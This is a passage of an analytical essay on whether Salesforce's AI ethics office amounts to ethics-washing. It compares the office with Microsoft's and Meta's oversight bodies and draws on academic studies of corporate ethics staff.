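Meta must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations, and it has adopted many of them. But in January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech without consulting the Board first. The Board criticised the changes that April, after they had taken effect.

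Microsoft's bodies are the most like Salesforce's, since they work inside the company and advise its leaders. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist who helped set up the Aether committee, said in 2018 that the company had cut off "significant sales" because of the committee's recommendations. He named no customers, so outsiders could not check the claim. If it is true, an advisory committee can stop sales without a veto when executives are willing to listen.

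In a later case that was easier to check, the *Guardian* reported in August 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had been protesting for months against the company's work with the Israeli military. Microsoft opened a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the services the unit used because Microsoft's terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft kept other business with the Israeli government.

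Smith applied a general rule on use to one government unit and did not need to drop a whole country or army as a customer. Salesforce could do the same under its framework. But Microsoft acted only after journalists found out what the unit was doing with the software, and Salesforce's procedure also depends on someone noticing and reporting a harmful use.

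## Is the charge of ethics-washing justified?

The charge is partly justified. The Office seems to have real influence over how Salesforce builds its AI products, so it is probably not just for show. But it has much less influence over which customers the company serves, which is what the protesters care about. Salesforce has advertised the Office in terms broad enough to cover both.

### Motive and conduct

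People who accuse a company of ethics-washing may mean that it praises ethics to improve its image or put off regulation, or that it advertises a commitment and does not live up to it. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, found both meanings in academic papers that define the term. They chose the second because outsiders can observe what a company does but not what it intends.

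The evidence on Salesforce's motives is ambiguous. Benioff announced the Office a few weeks after a protest, and the company then commissioned a survey that supplied a business case for it. In late 2024 the Office described ethical technology on its web page as "a core business imperative". A cynical company would do all of this, but so would a sincere one that had to justify the expense to shareholders. Showing that the Office's staff are sincere would not settle the question either, because executives can ignore their advice. Leaked documents might show why Salesforce set up the Office, but none seem to have surfaced.

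If ethics-washing is about conduct, serving CBP is not enough to prove it. A company that sold the agency the same software and never mentioned ethics might be acting badly, but it would not be pretending to be ethical. The charge also does not depend on whose ethics are right. A gun owner and an immigration activist could both make it, because it rests on comparing the company's conduct with its own claims.

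A lot therefore depends on which claims they pick. CBP's recruiting software arguably doesn't breach Salesforce's human rights principle, which covers only "direct use". But in 2020 the company described its mandate as avoiding harm to society and upholding everyone's basic human rights. That mandate had no such limit, and keeping the CBP contract fits it much less well. Biddle and colleagues don't say how closely a company's conduct has to match its advertising. The broader claim seems the fairer standard here, because few people who read it will know how much the word "direct" narrows the commitment.

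### What gives an ethics office power

Biddle and colleagues call an ethics office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but does not change what the rest of the organisation does. The opposite is an office with power, meaning that it can get other departments to do things they otherwise would not. They take their account of power from a 1971 theory by the organisation researcher David Hickson and colleagues, which sets three conditions:

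- The office copes with uncertainty. It helps the organisation handle decisions with unpredictable results, such as how regulators or the public will react to a product.
- It is hard to replace. Neither another department nor a contractor could easily do its work.
- It is central. Its work connects with that of many other departments, and the organisation would quickly suffer if it stopped.

An office must meet all three criteria, but meeting each to any degree is enough, and it does not need a veto. Google's short-lived council would still have failed this low standard, because it stood outside the company and nobody's work depended on it.

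Biddle and colleagues name Salesforce's Office as an example of an ethics office but do not assess it, so the verdicts below are not theirs. These verdicts rest largely on documents that Salesforce wrote or helped to produce.

| Condition | Power over products | Power over government sales |
|---|---|---|
| Copes with uncertainty | Supported | Contradicted |
| Hard to replace | Unknown | Unknown |
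| Connected with other departments' work | Supported | Contradicted |
| Company would quickly suffer without it | Unknown | Contradicted |

The Office's pre-launch reviews help product teams deal with uncertainty. But the Office has done badly on government sales by Benioff's standard of finding problems before they become protests, since the ICE pitch led to a bigger protest letter than the one in 2018. The Office may not have seen the trouble coming, or executives may not have acted on its advice.

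It is hard to tell whether Salesforce could replace the Office. Its staff know about biased data and accessible design and have built up more than eight years of experience. But the company has hired consultants for ethics work before, and its lawyers could probably write an AI policy that follows European law. The Office's survival is weak evidence that Salesforce needs its work, because a company might also keep a cheap office that only helped its image.

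The Office is well connected on the product side because it is part of the product organisation. If it were shut down, products might suffer, or they might only launch sooner. But the sales team can sign a government contract without the Office's involvement.

So the Office probably isn't symbolic where products are concerned, provided it is at least somewhat hard to replace. Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office gains power when the public, regulators or important insiders put pressure on the company, which may explain why the Office's influence is so uneven. European law puts pressure on Salesforce over what its AI does. Nothing comparable pushes it to turn down the American government, its biggest customer, and the employees who signed the 2018 letter were only about 2% of the workforce.

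### Salesforce's answers to its critics

Biddle and colleagues also argue that when outsiders lack evidence, a company that advertises an ethics office owes good-faith answers to people who question its claims. If it will not give them, outsiders have reason to suspect ethics-washing. Salesforce publishes much about the Office's procedures, but it would not comment on the leaked ICE documents or answer HR Brew about the 2026 letter. Under this rule, its silence counts against it, though not conclusively, because a company may have ordinary commercial reasons for not discussing a possible customer.

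An independent evaluation would be more useful than the company's answers, but neither Salesforce nor its critics seem to have cited one. The World Economic Forum study is not independent, because Salesforce employees helped write it and Salesforce helped start the project behind it in 2018.

### How an office with power can still serve ethics-washing

Salesforce could pass the test and still be ethics-washing. Biddle and colleagues describe three kinds of office that have power but can still serve ethics-washing: one with too few resources, one that is selectively committed to its principles, and one that wrongdoers in the company have co-opted.

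There is good evidence that the Office covers too little of what Salesforce does, since it reviews features rather than contracts. Whether it has enough staff is unknown. Salesforce carried out at least 610 AI reviews in the year to January 2026, more than two every working day, and how thorough they were depends on how many people did them.

A more serious possibility is selective commitment, in which the office usually follows its principles but the company regularly sets them aside when they are inconvenient, for example by releasing a system without review to meet a deadline. The firearms and immigration cases seem to fit. Salesforce gave up some e-commerce business over guns, where Benioff already favoured stricter rules, but kept CBP, which is part of a far bigger customer, the federal government.

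The comparison has weaknesses, though. Salesforce can argue that processing a gun sale differs from helping an agency hire, and its rule on private detention centres does affect immigration. Two cases are also too few to separate the influence of a rule's cost from that of Benioff's personal politics. The evidence supports the pattern, but it is unknown whether Salesforce has broken its own written principles.

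The tip-line proposal could provide a clearer test of the charge. If ICE bought the tool and broke the rule on automated decisions in Salesforce's AI policy, and Salesforce did nothing, the company would have set aside its own policy for an important customer.

Co-option would mean the Office was actively helping with misconduct. Biddle and colleagues imagine an ethics office that protects research subjects while covering up scandals elsewhere in the company. No evidence of anything like this has emerged at Salesforce, so whether it has happened is unknown, and critics would need much more evidence to make the accusation.

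### What ethics staff say about their work

Research on other companies can show whether the Office's limits are unusual. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission, and also drew on fieldwork at industry events. The interviewees are anonymous, so the study is evidence about the industry rather than any one firm.

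They found that three common beliefs shaped the work. The first, meritocracy, is that the industry's talented people can judge ethical questions for themselves, which makes it easy to dismiss critics who lack technical knowledge. The second, technological solutionism, is that a better tool or checklist will fix an ethical problem. The third, market fundamentalism, is that ethics work must not hurt profits. One informant said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money".

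Solutionism is the belief most relevant to the CBP dispute. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), Moss said that many of technology's most intractable social effects come from products that "work exactly as intended". CBP's recruiting software is a good example, since the employees did not complain that it was faulty.

Metcalf and colleagues also warned of two pitfalls, one of which they called "normalizing ethical mishaps". A company that manages ethics as a business risk decides how much harm it can tolerate, and may get used to more over time. They compared this with sociologist Diane Vaughan's history of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures and still came to treat signs of danger as normal.

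The other pitfall is "blinkered isomorphism", in which companies copy one another's ethics practices and end up with the same blind spots. They learn from public scandals but seldom hear about products a rival quietly dropped. Salesforce's procedure encourages imitation because staff look at what other leading technology companies are doing. This may have helped with guns, but it gives Salesforce a reason to keep pursuing ICE's business.

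The same secrecy makes it harder to judge the Office. If companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, an ethics office that stops bad products may look the same to the public as one that does nothing. The lack of known refusals at Salesforce is therefore only weak evidence against the Office.

### Research since 2023

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at how such staff get things done, drawing on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Ethics staff struggled to win any argument that might delay a launch. Managers wanted results in numbers, which are hard to produce for something like fairness. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Staff who raised problems often felt they were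 risking their careers.

Ali and colleagues nonetheless rejected ethics-washing as an "overly simplistic" explanation. Ethics staff did get products changed, mostly by persuading people one at a time. One of them avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. The results were inconsistent because they depended on who was listening. Many people the researchers contacted declined to talk, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the interviews may leave out some of the worst experiences.

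The people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted leaders to require early reviews and to let ethics staff insist on changes before launch. Salesforce's reviews and signed statements seem to provide much of this, at least on paper. But the researchers describe "means-ends decoupling", in which a company follows its procedure faithfully but the procedure does little to achieve its intended outcome. Without figures for delayed or cancelled launches, outsiders cannot rule this out at Salesforce.

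*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, reviewing 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, responsible AI work often depended on a few enthusiasts. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated jobs, regular testing for fairness, and internal oversight boards. Yet in more than 120 of the studies, researchers mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Several members of the review team work at Microsoft, which has an interest in the subject, though that finding is unfavorable to the industry. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the research describes the experience of ethics staff well but provides little evidence on whether they improve products.

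Two other recent papers are weaker evidence here. *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 30 employees at five British technology firms and concludes that a company's values can guide conduct when people there act on them. This is more hopeful, but it concerns company values rather than ethics offices, and firms that agree to such a study are probably better than average. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that competition can reduce an ethics team's influence while its formal role stays the same. Its examples are Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and it relies on documents, so it cannot show how decisions were made inside them. But Salesforce is competing hard to sell AI agents, and the same could happen there.

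### The case for imperfect offices

One defence of the Office is that it does some good even without power over contracts. Einstein's warnings about biased data may spare people an unfair prediction, whatever Salesforce sells to CBP. Biddle and colleagues accept that even posters about social responsibility could lead a researcher to think of a harm they would otherwise have missed. This is a good reason to keep the Office but a poor answer to the charge, which is about the gap between what Salesforce advertises and what it does. The company could close that gap by giving the Office more power or, much more easily, by saying plainly that the Office does not decide which customers Salesforce serves.

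Another defence is that if critics dismiss every ethics office as washing, a company gets no credit for running a good one and may as well save the money. Staff trying to win over their managers would then have less to offer them. This is a fair objection to blanket dismissal, but criticism is also a large part of why these jobs exist. Nearly all of Metcalf and colleagues' informants named outside pressure as a main reason for their roles. A company that earns praise just for opening an ethics office also has little reason to give it any power.

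Critics can avoid both problems by asking specific questions. Biddle and colleagues think that asking them can also help give an ethics office power. For Salesforce, the obvious questions are whether the Office reviewed the ICE pitch, what it recommended, and whether executives followed its advice.
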